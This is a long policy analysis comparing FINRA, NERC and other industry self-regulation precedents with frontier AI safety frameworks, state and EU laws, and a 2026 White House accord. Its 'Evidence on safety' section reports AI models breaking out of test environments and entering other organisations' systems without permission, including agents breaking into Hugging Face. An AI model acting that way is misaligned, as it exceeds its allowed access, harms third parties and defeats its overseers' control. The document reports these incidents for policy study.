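The makeup of NASD's board and committees explains much of this behaviour. Market makers held a majority or a large share of the seats on the governing board and dominated the trading committee. Industry members also sat on the district committees that decided whether to bring charges, judged the cases and admitted new members. Dealers were supposed to honour the prices they quoted. Against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, NASD brought only two formal cases for failing to do so in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993 and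 two in 1994. In 1995, while the SEC was investigating, it brought 13.

NASD was much stricter with firms that heavily used its automatic system for small orders. Market makers disliked the system because it could force them to trade at their quoted prices. NASD made violations of the system's rules an enforcement priority, and its New York office delayed or restricted applications from firms likely to be active users. NASD said it believed these firms were causing serious problems, and the SEC took no position on whether particular cases against them were justified. Even so, the difference in treatment is hard to explain without the market makers' influence.

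The SEC censured NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq* called the action the agency's harshest ever against a stock exchange. NASD put regulation and the market into separate subsidiaries, gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board, and took the power to approve charges away from the district committees. It also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement.

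The SEC admitted that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. Its lapse was harder to excuse because its own 1963 study had described dealers "holding hands" and quoting prices that only looked competitive. Public supervision did not uncover the convention for decades, and the SEC investigated only after outside research, lawsuits and newspaper reports prompted it to. Once it began investigating, it could subpoena recordings of traders' telephone calls and make NASD change its governance, which the economists could not have done.

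The separation didn't end the problem. In 2005 the SEC again criticised NASD for its oversight of Nasdaq, which became a separate exchange the following year. FINRA's board must now have more public than industry members. That majority is easy to verify but much harder to keep independent, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) notes a continuing concern that the public members' own interests may shift over time.

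### Constitutional limits on private enforcers

Brokers who lose before FINRA increasingly argue that the whole arrangement is unconstitutional. One argument relies on the private nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to give government power to a private body that no public agency adequately supervises. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in 1936 to strike down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a later coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a federal commission approved them. The Maloney Act follows the 1940 model for making rules, but it is less clear whether it does so for punishing brokers.

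Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, has taken the constitutional challenge to FINRA's authority furthest. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged unfair prices, and ordered it to stop and to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine sued FINRA that October. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm, alleging that it had violated the order more than 35,000 times and charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

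In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the court treated expulsion differently from a fine because expulsion would force the firm to close, and a later win at the SEC could not undo that. Justin Walker, one of the three judges, would have gone much further, disagreeing with the majority that review after the event is usually enough, according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*.

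The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. The same day, FINRA filed rule changes to give firms more time to seek SEC review of certain sanctions, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025). FINRA no longer expels a firm through the fast procedure before the SEC has had a chance to review the case.

Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's case in April 2026. She held that FINRA is private and subordinate to the SEC, which can change FINRA's rules and reverse its decisions. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes a lawyer for brokers, Dochtor Kennedy, who calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record FINRA compiled. This criticism is more serious than the argument about FINRA's legal status, because an agency can have full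 legal authority over a private body and still depend on that body's account of the facts, as the SEC did with NASD for years.

Alpine's claim to a jury trial remains undecided because Howell ruled that it belonged in an appeals court. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud. The majority in Smith's case said he "may well have been entitled" to one too, but did not decide the question because he had not raised it with the SEC. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that another broker has asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's fines, arguing that raising the issue with the SEC first would have been futile.

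Supervision also takes time. *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, an advocacy group, describes the ten-year case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalise him, the SEC took four to decide his appeal, and a second round took two more. The Alliance wants the courts to cancel his sanctions. It objects to the delay and to the SEC's lack of close supervision during FINRA investigations, but closer supervision would probably make cases slower unless the SEC had more staff.

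So far the courts have accepted private rule-making when a government agency has real power to reject the rules. They are more doubtful about penalties that private bodies impose before any public official has reviewed the case.

### Blackouts and voluntary standards

On 9 November 1965 a protective relay tripped at a power station in Ontario, and the failure spread, cutting power to about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. Congress considered giving a federal agency authority over reliability. The utilities instead set up NERC in 1968, and it wrote voluntary guides on matters such as how much spare capacity to hold.

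Utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, because a fault on one company's lines could black out its neighbours within minutes. Nuclear operators were similarly exposed to each other's failures. But NERC had no equivalent of INPO's insurance premiums, and no regulator was prepared to close a badly run transmission company.

By the late 1990s, expert panels convened by NERC and by the Department of Energy had both concluded that the standards needed legal force. Competition was replacing regional monopolies, and a company under pressure to cut costs could trim fewer trees or train fewer operators. Bills to make the standards mandatory failed in Congress.

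On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees. The company's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not understand what was happening. The blackout spread across eight states and Ontario and affected about 50 million people. American and Canadian investigators found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC could not fine it. Their first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

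Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. As in offshore drilling, the proposal predated the disaster that led to its adoption.

### What FERC can and cannot do

Section 215 required FERC to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in July 2006, according to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards* (2007).

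NERC's standards still start as consensus standards. A team drafts the text, and companies and other interested parties vote in groups such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. A draft needs about two-thirds of the vote, weighted so that no group can win just by having more members. NERC's independent trustees then adopt it and send it to FERC.

FERC can approve a standard if it is fair and in the public interest, or send it back. It can also order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject. It cannot write one itself, so it has less control over the text than the SEC has over FINRA's rules. Congress wanted FERC to respect NERC's technical expertise. Canadian provinces also use the standards, so it would be awkward for an American agency to draft them.

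Suppose NERC proposes that utilities inspect the trees near their lines every three years, and FERC thinks they should do it every year. FERC can reject the proposal, explain that three years is too long, and set a deadline for a new draft that deals with the problem. But the industry's drafting team may come back with a different solution, such as satellite monitoring, which FERC then has to judge on its merits.

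In 2022 the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could only check whether the rules fitted the statute and could not change them. Congress gave the commission that power about six weeks later. FERC's power over standards falls between what the commission had before and after that change, since FERC judges the merits of a standard and can demand another but cannot rewrite it.

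FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had proposed, and the approved standards became mandatory that June. Most of the other 24 depended on regional organisations to fill in the details first, as ACHR News' *Regulators Propose to Approve 83 Electric Reliability Standards* (2006) explains. FERC ordered significant improvements to 56 of the 83 it approved, so it approved only 27 of the 107, about a quarter, without requiring changes.

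FERC considered some of the standards inadequate even though they had nearly four decades of voluntary practice behind them. Engineers can fill in details missing from a voluntary guide, but vague wording becomes a problem when companies facing fines can dispute it. Rather than wait for better drafts, FERC approved the usable ones and ordered revisions. This gave it enforceable rules less than two years after the Act, but it had to enforce some that it considered inadequate.

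Congress set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. Actual fines are usually far smaller, but in 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million settlement over a 2008 blackout in South Florida. Regional organisations carry out most audits under NERC's supervision, and FERC can enforce the standards independently.

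| | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public | Owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid |
| Who adopts the rules | FINRA's board | Industry ballot, then independent trustees |
| Agency's power over the text | SEC can approve, reject or change it | FERC can approve it, send it back or order a new one |
| When a fine takes effect | After FINRA's own process, unless the firm appeals | After NERC files it with FERC and 30 days pass without a review |

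As the last row shows, FERC receives every penalty before it takes effect, whereas the SEC generally sees a FINRA case only if someone appeals. NERC would therefore be harder to attack on the constitutional ground that defeated FINRA's fast expulsions, although its rules are more exposed to the horse-racing argument.

### Winter advice in Texas

Winter preparation at power plants allows an unusually direct comparison between voluntary and compulsory practice. In February 2011 a cold snap froze equipment at power plants in Texas and the Southwest, and 4.4 million customers lost power at some point. Staff of FERC and NERC recommended measures such as insulating exposed pipes, heating sensor lines and inspecting both before each winter. Texas regulators had given similar advice after a freeze in 1989, and many of the plants that failed that year failed again in 2011.

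By this time NERC had been able to propose mandatory standards for four years, and FERC could have ordered one, but NERC published a voluntary guideline instead. Generators argued, reasonably, that plants in Minnesota and Texas need different protection. It was also unclear who would pay, since a Texas generator earned money by selling electricity and got nothing for being ready for a storm that might not come for ten years.

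The storm of February 2021 was much worse. Grid operators in Texas cut 20,000 megawatts of demand to avoid a complete collapse of the grid. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC and NERC staff found that freezing caused about 44 percent of the unplanned outages at power plants. In 81 percent of those cases, the temperature was still above the minimum at which the plant was supposed to work, so many owners either had not maintained their freeze protection or had overestimated it.

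Binding rules followed at the state and federal levels. In October 2021 Texas ordered generators to adopt winter measures that a consultant had recommended to the state in 2012. NERC had already begun drafting a standard after another cold snap in 2018, and FERC approved it in August 2021. It required plants to have cold-weather plans and train their staff. A tougher standard, which took effect in October 2024, requires plants to be able to run at an extreme cold temperature calculated for each site. Only 0.2 percent of winter hours since 2000, or roughly four hours in an average winter, have been colder than that temperature. Calculating it for each site resolves the objection about Minnesota and Texas, and NERC could have used this method in 2011.

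An earlier mandate would probably have kept some plants running in 2021, but it would not have prevented the crisis. Fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused about 31 percent of the outages, and section 215 gives NERC no authority over gas wells or pipelines. Texas got through a milder cold spell in January 2024 without cutting off customers, but the state had also added a great deal of solar and battery capacity by then, so this is weak evidence that the new rules worked.

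### How fast the two systems work

The process can be slow. The first cold-weather standard took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the 2011 recommendations, though most of that time passed before anyone started drafting. Once NERC and FERC treated the tougher standard as urgent, it took about three years to get from the staff report on the storm to the date plants had to comply.

NERC can move much faster. In April 2013 gunmen damaged transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. FERC waited until March 2014 to order a physical security standard, and gave NERC 90 days to write it. NERC delivered it in 77 days, and FERC then took another six months to approve it.

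In November 2013, more than six years after the first standards became mandatory, FERC reported that over 150 of its directives to NERC were still outstanding. FERC (2013) withdrew 41 that NERC had addressed in some other way, that duplicated others, or that only gave general guidance. It also let NERC retire 34 requirements that did little for reliability or repeated other standards. Some of the backlog was therefore unnecessary, but some of it consisted of weaknesses that FERC had identified and could not fix itself.

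Thomas, who proposes an equivalent of FINRA for AI, says a full FINRA rule change often takes a few months. That estimate covers only the SEC's part of the process, and FINRA often spends months consulting its members before it files. FINRA is still faster than NERC, probably because its staff can draft a rule without winning an industry ballot.

The regulated companies could use the ballot to block a standard that FERC had ordered. In 2010 FERC told NERC to fix this, and NERC changed its procedures so that the trustees could adopt a standard without a successful vote. The trustees first used this power in August 2024, for a standard that requires solar, wind and battery plants to stay connected during grid disturbances.

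## How far frontier AI safety frameworks have moved towards standards

No American agency supervises AI developers' safety rules the way the SEC supervises FINRA's. Each developer still writes its own framework. But California and the European Union now attach legal duties to these documents, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders audit their controls. In early December 2026 the answers to the six questions looked like this:

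| Question | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| What triggered the code? | Government pressure in 2023, then hacking by AI agents in 2026 |
| Who wrote it? | Each developer, except in the EU, where independent experts led the drafting of a common code |
| Who checks compliance? | Mostly the developers themselves, and the European Commission since August |
| What happens to violators? | Possible fines in the EU and California, but no stated penalty under the White House accord |
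| Where did the text end up? | On company websites, with California requiring developers to follow what they publish |
| Did safety improve? | Nobody has a good comparison |

### Frameworks and pledges since 2023

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three have an if-then structure, but they set different thresholds and differ on what happens if the safeguards are not ready.

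At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Four more companies signed later. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, including xAI, whose policy was still a draft. About 60 percent of the signatories had therefore kept the promise to publish, which is the easiest part of the agreement to check.

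Researchers have looked more closely at an earlier set of pledges, which 16 companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023. These covered security testing, information sharing and ways to identify AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, scored each company on its public disclosures. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

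A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero. The study is therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can verify the pledges than of how secure the companies are.

Once the government changed, there was also nobody with the authority to make the companies say whether they would keep their pledges. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 companies in November 2024 whether they would keep them under President Trump. Only a handful commented publicly. Inflection AI said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Companies that did not comment may still have kept their pledges, and some would probably have done the same testing anyway.

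### Anthropic's rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also said that tests often could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

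The argument is reasonable if competitors really would carry on, and it describes the free-rider problem well. But it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The main change by 2026 was in Anthropic's estimate of whether others would follow. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

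The pledge lasted 29 months, and Anthropic needed nobody's permission to remove it.

Anthropic has since moved the other way on outside checks. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed the company to giving third-party evaluators permanent employee-level access. That would let them examine far more than an assessor who visits once a year could, but the commitment is voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it.

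### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law built around the frameworks. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, but its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain how they have used national standards, international standards and accepted industry practices. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

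The law makes a developer's own commitments enforceable but sets few requirements for what they should be. If a framework promises a cyberattack test before every release and the developer skips one, the attorney general can sue. If the developer deletes the promise first, it only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its framework eight weeks after the law took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it.

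New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, but the act gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, and someone will have to decide before then what the auditors should measure. If they only check whether a developer follows its own framework, a company that promises little will pass easily. For example, a developer that promises to retest its models every four months and one that promises to test only before release could both get a clean report, though the second would have spent much less on testing.

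At a discussion on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said that his colleagues were considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wanted lawmakers to settle first what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on ISO and other established standards bodies.

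Congress may limit what the states can do. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan proposed on 19 November that federal law should instead override only weaker state laws. Someone would then have to judge whether, for example, an Illinois audit was stricter than a federal one.

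The outlook for any federal law is uncertain. Democrats will control Congress from January, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reporting among the leading proposals. It also reports no consensus on which could make it into a final bill, and President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. None of the three speakers at the December discussion expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

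### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has gone further than any American state. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, which leading models exceed.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, with about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to:

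1. write a safety and security framework and keep it up to date;
2. assess each model for at least four risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
3. decide in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable, and justify the choice;
4. send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market;
5. report serious incidents.

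Much of this comes from practices developers had already adopted. The Commission's experts took the central idea and wrote new text, as OSHA did with the oil industry's process-safety guidance.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, well over a thousand times California's penalty for a single violation.

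The developer still sets its own limit on acceptable risk, as a firm does under ISO/IEC 27001, but here the Commission can reject the developer's justification for that limit. How much this matters depends on how willing the Commission is to challenge a company's technical judgement. It has had these powers for only four months.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards

The AI Act lets developers use the EU's code to show compliance until European standards bodies produce harmonised standards. Firms that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act, but none exist yet for frontier models.

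CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations for general and electrical products, have a joint AI committee, JTC 21. The Commission asked it for standards on the Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. The standards cover topics including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025.

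These standards deal with how a particular product might harm people's health, safety or rights. If a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, the standards would apply to the tool. They would not help anyone decide whether the underlying model could teach a novice to make a pathogen or whether it might evade its developer's control.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, can apply directly to a frontier developer. It is structured like ISO/IEC 27001, but the risk assessment covers an organisation's AI systems and their effects on individuals and society. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

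The standard does not list dangerous capabilities, specify tests for them or set a threshold for withholding a model. A developer could include catastrophic risks in its assessment, and a serious one would, but two developers with very different limits on biological-weapons risk could hold the same certificate.

A standards body could contribute a lot without deciding how much risk is tolerable. It could specify how to run a particular test, how many attempts to give the model and how to report the uncertainty. A shared method would at least make developers' results comparable.

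### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies agree to run internal controls on their most capable models, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results.

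These arrangements resemble those for financial reporting at a large company. They specify who checks whom but let each developer decide what its controls are. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as quoted in KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). MMS similarly kept the option of regulating offshore drilling later in the 1990s, but did not use it for more than a decade.

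The administration has at least set dates. According to CNA, officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced that the companies would:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026;
- announce by the same day a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways;
- have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027;
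- "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January.

Companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must settle the standards the auditors will use. An auditor could help a client write them in January, but would then be judging its own advice. The standards are also internal to each company, so there could be six different sets.

The government has also started work. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should deal with the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one working group will handle the accord and that a defence official will build a system for developers to report breaches. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the 15 October meeting.

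The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the agreement, which it calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It thinks the voluntary form leaves room to adapt, and that publishing the promises could let the Federal Trade Commission act against a company that breaks them. That would give the agreement some force without a new statute, but it would also reward vague promises, which are harder to break.

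The Cato Institute objects that the document doesn't say what sanctions the government could impose or who decides whether controls are "robust", which gives officials wide latitude to punish a company they dislike. It also objects that a new developer that never signed would owe nothing, unless a court decided that the accord had become the industry's standard of care. The Institute sees developers' freedom to choose auditors without a government licence as an advantage, but the record of card-security assessors suggests that it is a weakness.

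Other critics object to the whole approach. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told KIOS that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and pointed to recent hacking incidents at the companies concerned.

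### A FINRA or an FAA for AI

The accord creates no new institution. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, had proposed one in July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight, funding mostly from industry, and a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

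The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would submit those models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and would eventually write its own, which developers could not see in advance. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

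The proposal came after the Commerce Department put two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls in June, days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was, but had to switch both models off worldwide for two weeks. This gave the companies a commercial reason to want a published procedure, and TechCentral, a South African news site, presents the plan largely as a response to that pressure. Clark and Hadfield's point about industries organising early to shape regulation seems to apply here. Even with a standards body, the government could still impose export controls.

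Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the proposal, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. From its first day, the agency would have the power to block a model's release.

Hassabis's and Amodei's proposals would both lead to compulsory tests before release. They disagree mainly over who could refuse a release, and when. Hassabis's body could start work without waiting for Congress and could pay salaries that attract good engineers, since the developers would fund it. But it would start without any power to refuse a release, and Hassabis does not say in his proposal who would decide that the tests are good enough to become compulsory. Amodei's agency would have that power from the start, but Congress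 would first have to pass a law creating it.

Hassabis's plan would probably also need a law. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the new body, and describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations. FERC's authority over NERC looks like another example, but neither agency's statute covers AI models. Without a new law, a private body that blocked model releases would be open to the constitutional arguments brokers have made against FINRA.

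Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told TechCentral that comparable international bodies worked because countries faced real consequences for not complying. Without such consequences, he said, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis also wants the rules to cover models from every country but doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. A ban on deployment in the United States would give it some leverage, though very little over a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

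The Council on Foreign Relations thinks a body modeled on FINRA could work, depending on several details. Developers would fund their own evaluators, much as companies paid the credit-rating agencies whose ratings lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The Council proposes that neutral funders pay for defining "safe" and "tested", and that industry money pay for shared testing equipment. It also wants the body to have guaranteed access to models, which evaluators now get at each company's discretion. A body that held every developer's unreleased models would also be a prime target for spies, a problem FINRA has never faced.

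### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Most other details of the plan come from unnamed sources.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body for frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites "people familiar with the matter" as saying that the body would have no government oversight and would launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports its provisional name and planned functions, which include standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but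 notes that The Next Web had not verified the report. There was no account of what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

The three companies had reportedly wanted federal oversight, but the draft executive order that would have provided it stalled in the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a longer Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, says that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed the order, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The working group had reportedly not decided whether the body should test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

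Calling this a FINRA model is misleading if the oversight is gone. Courts uphold FINRA's fines because the SEC can overturn them and Congress made membership compulsory. Without either, the body would have roughly the powers of the chemical manufacturers' association in 1990. It might still be useful, since certifying auditors would address a gap in the White House accord and a common format for incident reports would help everyone. But a developer that found the standards too expensive could leave. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety and prefers each company to take responsibility for its own products.

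Some people in the industry also worry that the body could shut out competitors, particularly open-source developers, because its founders would decide which models need assessment. The founders had not yet settled the membership and voting rules that would determine whether it could count as a consensus standards body under OMB's definition.

The plan also drew outside criticism. Stan reports that Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, was critical too. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, also criticized the plan in September.

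In November ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". They agreed to allow some independent testing and to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

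On 4 December King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which companies had helped to write, at a reception attended by executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. They state that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but only courts and legislatures can settle that question of liability.

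### Evidence on safety

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which have some of the best-known frameworks, have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet. In one of OpenAI's incidents, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

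These incidents show that a framework does not guarantee control of a model during testing. They are much weaker evidence on whether frameworks reduce risk, because developers without a framework may have had similar incidents and not noticed them or not disclosed them. Nearly all the leading American developers now have a framework, so few comparable companies are left to serve as a control group. The same problem made it hard to judge INPO.

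Checking is also getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is becoming more difficult to understand why models do what they do. The Council on Foreign Relations says that models change between tests, and that the tests become less useful as models reach the maximum score.

The new reporting duties should eventually produce better data, but data from the first few years will be difficult to interpret. Suppose ten serious incidents happened in 2026 and companies disclosed five. If eight happened in 2027, and New York's 72-hour rule and the federal reporting system captured all of them, the reported count would rise from five to eight even though safety had improved.

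## What made codification succeed

Older industries have had decades to answer the same six questions. The table covers the seven precedents, with separate rows for FINRA and NERC because their histories differ.

| Precedent | Trigger | Who wrote the text | Who checks | Penalty | Where the text ended up | Did safety improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Rising security breaches | British companies, a ministry and BSI, then ISO and IEC | Certifier paid by the firm | Loss of the certificate | International standard, some contracts | Unknown |
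| PCI DSS | Card theft and four overlapping programmes | Card companies | Assessor paid by the merchant, or the merchant itself | Monthly charges, loss of card acceptance | Contracts, and wholly or partly in three state laws | Unclear |
| Responsible Care | Bhopal, 1984 | Trade association | Members, then outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Private code | Probably fewer accidents, but no cut in pollution |
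| INPO | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Industry body | Visiting teams of peers | Peer pressure, higher premiums | Mostly private, but shaped a federal training rule | Probably, but INPO's share is unknown |
| Offshore drilling (RP 75) | Regulator's proposal, 1991, then Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Trade association | Operators, then independent auditors under the 2013 rule | None until 2010, then fines or loss of the right to operate | Federal regulation | Unknown |
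| Biosafety levels | Laboratory infections, fear of recombinant DNA | Scientists and public agencies | Local committees, with federal inspectors for some agents | Loss of funding | Guidance, grant conditions, some local law | Unknown |
| FINRA | New Deal law on industry codes, 1933 | Industry association under the SEC | FINRA's staff | Fines, suspension, a bar from the industry | Private rules with legal force | Unclear for investors |
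| NERC | Blackouts of 1965 and 2003 | Industry ballot, with FERC's approval | Regional organisations | Fines | Mandatory federal standards | Unclear |

### Binding rules and safer industries

A code can succeed by becoming binding or by making an industry safer, and in these cases the two were largely unrelated. FINRA and NERC rules bind nearly every firm they are meant for, as RP 75 does offshore, while Responsible Care binds only companies that choose to join its trade association. Yet the evidence of a safety gain is strongest for Responsible Care, and there is no similar evidence for RP 75.

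Voluntary codes are easier to evaluate than compulsory rules, but that doesn't mean they work better. Researchers could study Responsible Care because some firms stayed outside it, and a compulsory rule leaves no such comparison group. A regulator can keep one for a while by phasing a rule in, with some firms complying a year before others.

### Disasters

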